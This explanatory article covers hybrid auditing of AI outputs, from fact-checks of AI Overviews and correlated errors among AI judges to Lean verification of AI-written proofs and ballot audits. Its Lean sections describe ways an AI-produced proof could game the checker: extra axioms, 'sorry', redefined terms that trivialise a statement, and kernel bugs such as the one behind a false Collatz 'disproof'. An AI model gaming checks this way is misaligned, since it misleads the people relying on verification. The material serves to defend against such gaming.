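# Hybrid auditing of AI outputs by machines, people, outside auditors and communities

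## What hybrid auditing is and what it is meant to secure

Hybrid auditing combines computer programs, human reviewers, independent organisations and open communities to check the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI). The checkers keep records that let anyone entitled to do so repeat the check. An output may be a paragraph of text, a mathematical proof, a score for a job applicant or a decision to take down a post. Such arrangements have developed separately in mathematics, elections, medicine and public administration, mostly under other names. They are meant to keep verdicts reached with the help of AI open to correction, though they cannot rule out errors. Someone who thinks a verdict is wrong should be able to find out what it is based on, show the error and get the verdict changed.

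### One AI answer and four kinds of checker

Google shows many of its users an AI Overview, a short answer written by a language model that appears above the search results with links to sources. In spring 2026, one overview stated that Artemis II, a crewed space mission, orbits the Moon. The sources it cited described a flight that would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives this sentence as an example of a claim that its own references contradict.

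They found it with an automated check, meaning a test that a program or another AI model runs without a person judging each case. A language model split each overview into single factual claims, compared every claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels, from clear support to contradiction. The check covered 98,020 claims from 40 days of searches, and 11.0% of them lacked support. Most of these did not appear in the retrieved text; 2.7% of all claims contradicted it. No team of readers could have covered that much text in the time. But the check only compares claims with the cited pages, so a false claim passes if the page makes it too. The check also misses facts that the model leaves out when it splits an overview into claims. Two people who went through 100 overviews by hand found 273 such facts.

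A human reviewer is a person inside the process who judges individual outputs, before or after they take effect. A reviewer who knows a little about spaceflight will notice that the word "orbits" is wrong without opening any source, and can judge whether the error matters to the person asking. But reviewers tend to judge a text as a whole. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, took four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source, and had five language models judge the same summaries sentence by sentence. The human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than they followed a strict rule under which one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. This held with all five models on two of the collections, and with three of the five on the other two. The team then looked at summaries that people had passed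 although all five models objected to the same sentence. An annotator checked 78 such sentences against their sources and found that 61 were wrong. The sample is small, but an overview with nine sound sentences and one wrong one about orbiting the Moon is the kind of text that such reviewers would pass.

A third party is a person or organisation outside the one whose system or output is being examined. Xu and colleagues, who work at a university, are a third party to Google. They could compare thousands of overviews, which no single user can do, and check the results against Google's statement that overviews "generally don't hallucinate" as other language-model products might. But they could not inspect the system itself. Google does not publish the rules that determine when an overview appears, so the team had to infer them from 55,393 searches, all sent from one region of the United States.

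Community verification means checking by an open or broad group, such as volunteers, a profession or the people affected. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a platform where users report AI outputs they find harmful, and other users judge whether each report is clear, relevant and reasonable and whether they can see the harm. Such a group knows about circumstances that test designers didn't think to list, and its members ask questions that nobody commissioned. In January 2026 the information-systems researcher H. Kemal İlter published an automated audit of 50 survey papers on language models, which put the share of untraceable "phantom" citations at 17.0%. A reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of failures, which led to a second audit using the surveys' source files. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) now puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%,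 or 13 out of 9,012. The auditing program had produced most of the phantoms by garbling text when extracting it from PDF files. But nobody had a duty to ask that question, and a community may never check.

### Reviewing an output and verifying it

Reviewing an output means asking whether it looks right, while verifying it means asking what it rests on and whether that basis holds up. In *Don't Trust. Verify*, Rochia (2026), a former compliance officer, argues that company policies on AI mostly require review, by having a person approve the output, and rarely require verification. In Rochia's example, staff approve an AI-written summary of a regulation because it reads well and agrees with what they already believe. Weeks later somebody questions a decision based on the summary, and nobody can reconstruct the inputs, assumptions and alternative readings behind it. The distinction is useful,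 though this is an opinion piece and offers no data on how often such things happen. A reader reviews the Artemis sentence by judging whether it is plausible, and begins to verify it by opening the cited page.

Verification needs an evidence trail: the stored sources, data, code, logs and decisions on which an output or verdict rests. Fields differ in what they store and in what format. A verdict is re-auditable if the trail lets someone who does not trust the first checker repeat the check. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an auditing system that issues a receipt with a digital fingerprint of the evidence. Anyone with the recorded evidence can recompute the fingerprint, which guards against later tampering but does not show whether the evidence was good in the first place. İlter's archive does more to help people assess the evidence itself. It holds the code,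 the saved database responses and the basis for each verdict, so a critic can dispute a single reference.

Even a sound and repeatable check can test something other than the original claim. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, separate three things: the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool works on, and the verdict the tool returns. A reliable tool secures the step from artefact to verdict, but not the step from claim to artefact. Suppose the splitting program had turned the Artemis sentence into "Artemis II is a crewed mission". The tool would have correctly returned "clear support", and the error about the orbit would have gone undetected. Eigner and colleagues therefore want the auditor to put each artefact back into an ordinary sentence and compare it with the original claim, and a person to decide wherever the original has two possible readings.

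### What makes a verdict contestable

A verdict is contestable if a challenge can show an error and get the verdict changed. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision" and add that challenges can bring systemic errors to light. Election researchers have a separate, formal definition for voting systems. The literature on AI mostly concerns decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan, and yields four conditions for contestability.

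The person must know that there is a verdict. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) draws several requirements from submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, including notification, an explanation that supplies grounds, and a process that people can actually use. AI Overviews do poorly on notification because, as Xu and colleagues point out, many users may not realise that a machine wrote the answer.

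The person must also have access to the basis of the verdict. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. "You would have got the loan with $5,000 more income" is recourse. It helps an applicant plan, but it gives hardly any reason to think the refusal was a mistake.

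Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the same point formally. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is simply y, which nobody can observe in advance. A lender therefore works with p(x), the probability of repayment given the applicant's features x, and lends if p(x) is above a threshold τ. A decision that follows this rule with the true probability and the true features is epistemically correct. In practice the lender has only a model's estimate of p and a file that may contain mistakes. The applicant can contest the actual decision on normative grounds if it differs from y, and on epistemic grounds if it differs from what p(x) and τ imply. Three kinds of evidence can support such a challenge:

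- other models, equally well supported, that disagree about this applicant;
- a wrong entry in the file that changes the result once someone corrects it;
- further facts about the applicant that would overrule the prediction.

According to the paper, standard explanations of a model's behaviour show at most that the model makes some errors in cases similar to the applicant's. The framework holds decision-makers to their own principles, so a successful challenge is hard to refuse. For the same reason, it does not help applicants who think the threshold itself is unfair.

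Someone independent must hear the challenge and have the power to change the result. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for an accessible channel, an impartial review within published time limits, and remedies that reverse or correct the outcome when warranted. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model where the reasoning depends on it. Abiri warns that an appeal without these safeguards is only for show.

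Independent people often lack that access. *Radical Proposal* (2021), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), sets out the researcher Deb Raji's plan for opening AI systems to outside auditors in the United States. A national incident-reporting system would help to decide what to audit first, an oversight board would certify auditors and set standards, and regulators would arrange for certified auditors to get access to company data. Raji complained that companies' internal audits mostly happen before a system goes into use and rarely become public, and that some companies had responded to outside auditors with lawsuits. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, discussed the design of such an audit system in more detail. At a workshop recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of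 the non-profit Humane Intelligence still described it as normal that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Many speakers there wanted safe harbours, which would legally protect outsiders who test AI systems in good faith.

### The arithmetic of layers

Several checkers ought to catch more than one. How much more depends on a quantity that people seldom measure.

Take 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. A program catches 80% of the wrong ones and leaves 100. A human reviewer then catches 60% of those and leaves 40:

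500 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 40

The calculation assumes that the reviewer does as well on the errors the program missed as on errors in general, which is not guaranteed. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, would catch 300 of the 500 errors. If all 300 are among the 400 that the program catches, the reviewer adds nothing and 100 errors remain. If the 300 include every error the program missed, none remain. So even if the two success rates, 80% and 60%, are known exactly, anywhere from 0 to 100 errors could remain.

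Checkers that tend to miss the same things have correlated errors. A weak second checker with different blind spots can therefore be more useful than a strong one with the same blind spots. If a program misses 100 errors, a person who catches only 30% of them leaves 70, while a second copy of the program leaves all 100. People who work with a machine can also start to miss the errors it misses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and a reviewer who sees that the machine has marked an output "passed" may approve an error they would have caught unaided.

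AI checkers' errors are strongly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not make better cross-checks. Using a different type of automated judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and models built for making decisions.

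Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the correlation into a number of votes. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had already labelled. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives n = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same sort could not raise n above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%. If the program and the reviewer in the example above had the same correlation, about 78 errors would survive instead of 40. That figure is only an illustration, because the correlation is between AI models and the reviewer is a person.

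Kohli estimates that human panels were roughly twice as independent as model panels. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the majority view of those same people defined the right answer. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and people often disagree on the task. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models do better.

Besides missing errors, the program can flag sound outputs by mistake. If it flags 5% of the 9,500 sound outputs, it raises 475 false alarms alongside its 400 true ones, and a reviewer who accepted every flag would reject more good outputs than bad. İlter's first audit erred toward false alarms.

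### Design principles as hypotheses

Advocates of hybrid auditing broadly agree on how to build it. Their recommendations are plausible, but most rest on argument and on analogy with older kinds of audit, so it seems best to treat them as hypotheses and ask what evidence would count against each.

- Use independent checkers. Eigner and colleagues want tools with different grounds of trust, and they concede that such tools fail in different cases only by assumption. If a mixed group misses the same errors as its best member, the extra checkers are mostly an expense.
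- Store the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, includes traceable processes among its principles, next to secure access and independent auditors. A trail that nobody ever follows would secure rather little.
- Give a person authority over the final verdict. In the scheme of Eigner and colleagues a human decides at four fixed points, from stating the claims at the start to confirming doubtful entries in the record at the end. This helps only if people overturn wrong verdicts more often than they spoil right ones.
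- Escalate hard cases to someone with more time or expertise. The difficulty lies in recognising them. Disagreement between checkers is the obvious signal, but on Kohli's figures a rule of that kind would have sent 681 of the 1,000 items to a person and still let through 29 on which all nine models agreed and were wrong.
- Provide a route of appeal. The number of appeals says little by itself. It matters more how many of them change the result, whether the people with good grounds are the ones who appeal, and whether anyone then corrects the rule or the model that produced the error.

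## AI-written proofs checked by software and by mathematicians

A program can check a mathematical proof more completely than any other AI output. Once a proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can test every step, and the result does not depend on who runs the test. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and several of the proofs were far too long for anyone to read. Programs did most of the checking, but people still had to decide whether the checked theorem matched the announced one, which was sometimes the harder job.

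### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason to choose Lean over similar languages. Mathlib is a shared library of more than two million lines, curated by human experts, that covers most undergraduate mathematics and much of what graduate students learn.

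A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, which is code that defines the claim, and a proof, which is code meant to establish it. The proof's author rarely spells out every logical step. Instead, the author gives instructions, such as "argue by induction on n", and a part of Lean called the elaborator expands them into a complete proof in which every step follows a basic rule of Lean's logic. A smaller program, the kernel, then checks this proof and rejects it if any step breaks a rule. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, which should reject a bad proof even if the elaborator has bugs or a dishonest author bypasses it.

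Proofs also start from axioms. Lean has three standard ones, which most mathematicians readily accept: statements that imply each other are equal; one can choose an element from any non-empty collection; and objects linked by a relation become equal when grouped by that relation. But authors can add their own axioms. A file that declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line, and Lean will compile the file. Authors can also write the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A short command reveals both by listing everything a theorem assumes.

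How much checking a proof needs depends on where it comes from. Lean's official guidance, *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This is reasonable because training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its file also rewards any trick that gets a file accepted.

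### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it.

Does the formal statement match the informal one? Buzzard's example is a short piece of code that defines a statement named after Fermat's Last Theorem. It claims that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

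aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles it anyway because it is well-formed. This mistake would do little lasting harm, since no proof of a false statement should compile. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the author had required a, b and c to be positive and, by mistake, equal to one another, the claim would reduce to 2aⁿ ≠ aⁿ. A two-line proof of that would pass every check as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

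Anyone with a laptop can check whether the code for a small project compiles, but a large proof can need much more memory. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long, it asked Buzzard to look at it. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, since unknown code could in theory delete every file on the machine, and soon ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claim about the proof before seeing it compile. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

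A submission could appear to prove a famous theorem by changing a definition somewhere in its thousands of files so that the statement becomes trivially true. A tool called Comparator guards against this. People first write a challenge file, which contains the intended statement with `sorry` in place of a proof and depends only on a trusted library. Comparator then checks whether the submission proves the same statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms.

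A proof can exploit a bug in the kernel. A way to check for this is to run the proof through other kernels written by different people. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Buzzard recommends Comparator for this too, in its "paranoid" mode, which runs several kernels in turn.

None of this requires a rare specialist, at least for ordinary papers. Taylor reports that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation to check with confidence that AI-written code matched Taylor's own theorems. But an outsider would first have to work out exactly what the paper is meant to claim, which its author already knows.

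### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and a result took about three hours of computing on average. OpenAI warned that the papers had reached different stages of verification. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes its warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

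OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that the error also broke. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public change log and, as Constantin reports, promised to keep every earlier version available, so a mathematician who had cited a withdrawn paper can still find out what it contained and why it failed.

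About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, so roughly 400 did not. Three of those 400 were withdrawn, but this doesn't establish a low error rate, because nobody could have checked the rest in a day. The number mostly reflects which mistake was found first. The withdrawals do show how an error spreads when a model builds one result on another, since a single wrong sign led to all three.

Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main result is correct either, because the code may not cover that result. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI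 never claimed otherwise about the code. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI went public while some of the formal versions were incomplete, and released what it had.

A reader who took "has Lean code" to mean "is proved" would therefore be wrong about roughly one theorem in eight. The mistake is easy to make. Fortnow's catalogue of the release, for instance, puts a "Lean" badge on each group of results that has formal code, but the badge shows only that code exists, and readers have to find out for themselves what it proves. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet gone through all four questions, but that there was no particular reason to expect failures.

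Even when the code proves the main theorem, it need not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, separate two tasks an AI may perform when it turns a written proof into Lean. It may look for any formal proof of a given statement, using the text as a guide, or it may translate the text faithfully, definition by definition and step by step. Lean can confirm that the AI has found a formal proof, but cannot compare that proof with the written one. If the written proof has a gap, the AI can work around it, and the compiled code will not show that the gap was there.

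Bastounis and colleagues examined the proof that OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concerns solutions that "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. They also proved that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is itself a problem no computer can solve in general. That theorem covers all possible texts, including perverse ones, and does not estimate how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. The Navier–Stokes example matters more in practice. Such a mismatch does not make the formal theorem false, but a mathematician who borrows a lemma from the written paper is relying on something that Lean has not checked.

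### Certifying 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all these other points have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalisation to a wider family of functions.

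The proof came only as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for ordinary refereeing. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The certificate addresses Buzzard's four questions in order.

**The statement.** Mathlib had contained a formal version of the hypothesis before the proof appeared, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the code. In ordinary notation it reads:

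if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then Re(s) = 1/2

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to check by hand. The definition of the natural numbers matters here, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Because they start at 0, the expression −2(n + 1) correctly runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the list would begin at −4, and the zero at −2 would be a counterexample that made the statement false. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

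Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same file of raw proof data. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules on the day of the announcement. He also ruled out tampering with Mathlib by comparing the compiled copy with the official one byte for byte. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Community members wrote a separate file that isolates the theorem's statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of the newer checker con-leche, then compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem. Both confirmed that the two statements were the same.

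Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. According to Sutherland's log, nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche checked 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes on 64 threads. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The log also lists runs that produced no verdict. For example, the version of con-leche that shipped with Lean could not check the proof because it did not support one type of definition in it, so Sutherland used a newer version.

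The checkers worked on an export of the proof, a plain list of definitions and proof steps that takes up about 62 gigabytes when unpacked. Checkers read this list as data and never execute anything in it. Compiling the Lean library, by contrast, runs code that its author wrote, which could in principle interfere with a checker on the same machine. Sutherland published the export with its digital fingerprint and the commands for the check, so a sceptic can repeat it on the same file.

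Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, separately checked the proof using the archive that Alpöge had published. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that everything passed, and supplies the scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he encountered. Both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. The verdicts came from the kernels, which anyone can run without Claude. If Claude had given the verdicts, its involvement would be a serious weakness.

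A finished piece of AI-written mathematics can be audited again within a day, even if it is very large. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement fits on one line and experts had agreed on that statement in advance.

### A committee for the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory had no such agreed statement. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that a quantum version of it exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI brought the result to a group of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. The experts, who had neither expected nor asked for the result, decided to check it before letting anyone else see it or the 1,147-page written proof. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians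 were pressing for publication by early November.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) includes a statement of 3 November in which the committee members describe comparing the formal definitions and problem statements with those standard in physics and mathematics. They were also checking that the formal version agreed with the informal one. They did not need to repeat the proof checking done by Lean's kernel.

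In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The announced result was right, but a correct Lean check of the original theorem would not have shown it. Eigner and colleagues had warned in general terms that a tool can check an artefact with perfect reliability even when the artefact does not quite express the claim.

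The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean does not check for this, because a formal proof records which theorems it uses but not who first thought of using them that way. Only people who know the field's history are likely to notice the omission.

The decision to withhold the material was controversial, and the committee grants that there are good arguments on both sides. A short delay allows a result to appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. Such an account would have helped readers of OpenAI's October manuscripts with the 38 theorems whose code proves something other than the stated theorem. But while the evidence stays private, nobody outside the group can repeat a check or find an error the group has missed. Douglas and colleagues still think a check before release is valuable,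 but concede that the group applying a delay should not set the rules for it. They released all the remaining material that day, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems they already knew about.

### Definitions that nobody has read

The Yang–Mills committee could read the definitions behind its theorem, but in other cases there may be too many to read. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that uses over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to define its terms.

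A finished proof raises the same difficulty. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of these lines affect what the statement means, because they define the groups on the list, including the 26 exceptional ones known as sporadic groups. In November 2026, Buzzard reported having met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

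Buzzard replies that the proof is itself by far the strongest evidence available for the definitions. This reasoning works only for mistakes that would make the theorem false. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, so that it described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. If a definition were instead too broad and let in groups that do not belong, the list would still be complete and the proof would still be valid. To rule that out, someone has to read the 5,600 lines or move the definitions into a library such as Mathlib, where experts vet them once for everybody.

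### The kernel bug of 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

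de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it got through. Leonardo de Moura is the chief architect of Lean. Lean allows users to define new kinds of object by listing the ways to build them. Some definitions are nested, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees, and the kernel handles these by generating an auxiliary definition behind the scenes. If part of the original definition played no role in building the objects, it disappeared from the auxiliary one, and the kernel never checked it. A proof could hide a meaningless expression in that spot and use it to derive a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the failure of the Collatz conjecture followed too.

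Nanoda did check that spot, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying a name elsewhere, and the hidden expression was of the type that this bug let through. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, and the false proof passed only the outdated version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a small example, and Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour.

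Lawrence Paulson, a veteran builder of proof assistants, thinks the episode counts against using a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had passed the kernel, and he likens the arrangement to towing a spare car that breaks down together with the first. He also thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. Other systems, such as HOL Light, start from a handful of basic principles and derive the handling of complicated definitions from them, so a mistake in that part cannot produce a false theorem.

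De Moura answers that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, so the second checker did make cheating harder. Better evidence came soon afterwards, when an OpenAI researcher used a cybersecurity model to search Lean's kernel for more bugs and found several, all of which nanoda caught. Paulson's claim may still hold for proofs that people had published, but it no longer supports the conclusion that a second checker is useless. However, the independence of the checkers matters a good deal. Lean4lean shared the bug in the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design, an example of correlated errors.

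De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker that has its own mathematical proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the close supervision of the developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This assurance is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner produced a second version in Rust, con-ron, which relies on different software. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

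On Paulson's point about size, de Moura reports that work on simpler kernels is under way. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models have become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that there was a short spike of such bugs in 2026. But Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to.

### Hardware few people own

Even when anyone is allowed to repeat a check, few people may have the hardware to do it. Comparator needed roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 of disk space for the Riemann proof, according to Sutherland, and the fastest alternative needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary laptops have much less. Dozens of people could take part because universities own suitable machines and cloud companies rent them out, but they were not a random sample of mathematicians.

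De Moura mentions one proof project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers will not scale to such sizes. Plans to address this include a more compact export format and checkers that process only what has changed.

Shortening the proofs may also help. Five days after the Riemann announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with identical theorem statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's team ran the paranoid mode on it, and all six kernels accepted the proof after five hours.

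Checking a proof takes less work than discovering one. A group of mathematicians who advise AI companies, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, worries about a "two-tier system" in which companies with private models get ahead of everyone else. Constantin reports that the group asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. A formal proof contains none of this information, so outsiders can confirm that the theorem is true without knowing what it took to find the proof or how often the same model failed.

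### Certification without understanding

Many mathematicians would say the certification leaves out what they care about most. They read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and to find ideas they can use elsewhere. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranks recent AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, and puts the Riemann proof at the least digested end, among proofs that exist only in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to hold up, but thought mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines and that distilling the ideas would take years.

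One reply is that checking a proof and understanding it are separate jobs, and that people can do the second with more confidence once a computer has done the first. Taylor describes using formal checks as "checkpoints" in papers of more than 100 pages, where a mistake in one part can invalidate the whole argument, and says they make it possible to take bigger risks. A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same generalised hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft Vakil passed on reports of problems that several readers had found with the help of AI models.

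Work on explaining the proof has begun, also with AI. Rubinstein used models from three companies to write a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone. The 265-page second version, dated 22 November, derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen further hypotheses in classical language, proves none of the thirteen outright, and lists what remains to be written. Rubinstein calls it a working draft and an aid to study. Lean has certified the theorem but not the prose that explains it, so readers of such a guide face the problem that Bastounis and colleagues described and will have to check the explanation themselves.

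## Hand counts of ballots and the arithmetic of spot checks

A vote-scanning machine gives a verdict on every ballot, but nobody can prove its total correct the way Lean checks a theorem. Election officials check the total by having people reread some of the paper ballots, and statisticians have worked out how many are enough. Much of the same arithmetic applies to an AI judge, a model that passes or fails the outputs of other AI systems.

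### Software independence

In the most widely used voting system in the United States, voters mark paper ballots with a pen and an optical scanner reads them. The scanner's software may contain bugs, or someone may have tampered with it. Rivest and Wack (2006) therefore proposed that such systems be "software independent", meaning that an unnoticed fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in who wins.

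To test whether a voting system is software-independent, Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, imagines an adversary who can secretly replace all its software. The system depends on its software if the adversary could then rig an election without fear of detection. A touchscreen machine that keeps only electronic records fails this test, while an optical scanner passes because people can still count the paper ballots. In the strong form of software independence, officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election.

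Rivest sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". This is because nobody can test complex software thoroughly enough to rule out every fault that might change a result. Rivest also considered running systems from several vendors side by side, much as Lean's users run several kernels, but doubted that this would work in practice. Paper ballots have the advantage of being independent of all the software.

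### Evidence that other people can see

Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, object that this definition leaves open who has to detect an error and whether that person can prove it. A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen computer that prints a completed ballot for the voter to hand in. If a voter chooses candidate A and the device prints candidate B, the voter may notice but cannot prove the error to a poll worker, because nobody else saw what the voter touched. Rivest had classed such devices as software independent. He assumed that enough voters would check the printout, and he did not require tangible proof of every fault.

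Appel and colleagues cite evidence against that assumption. At a polling place in Tennessee in 2018, half the voters did not look at the printed ballot, and the others spent an average of four seconds on eighteen or more choices. In a simulated election, researchers altered the devices to change one vote on every ballot, and only 6.6% of voters told a poll worker that something was wrong.

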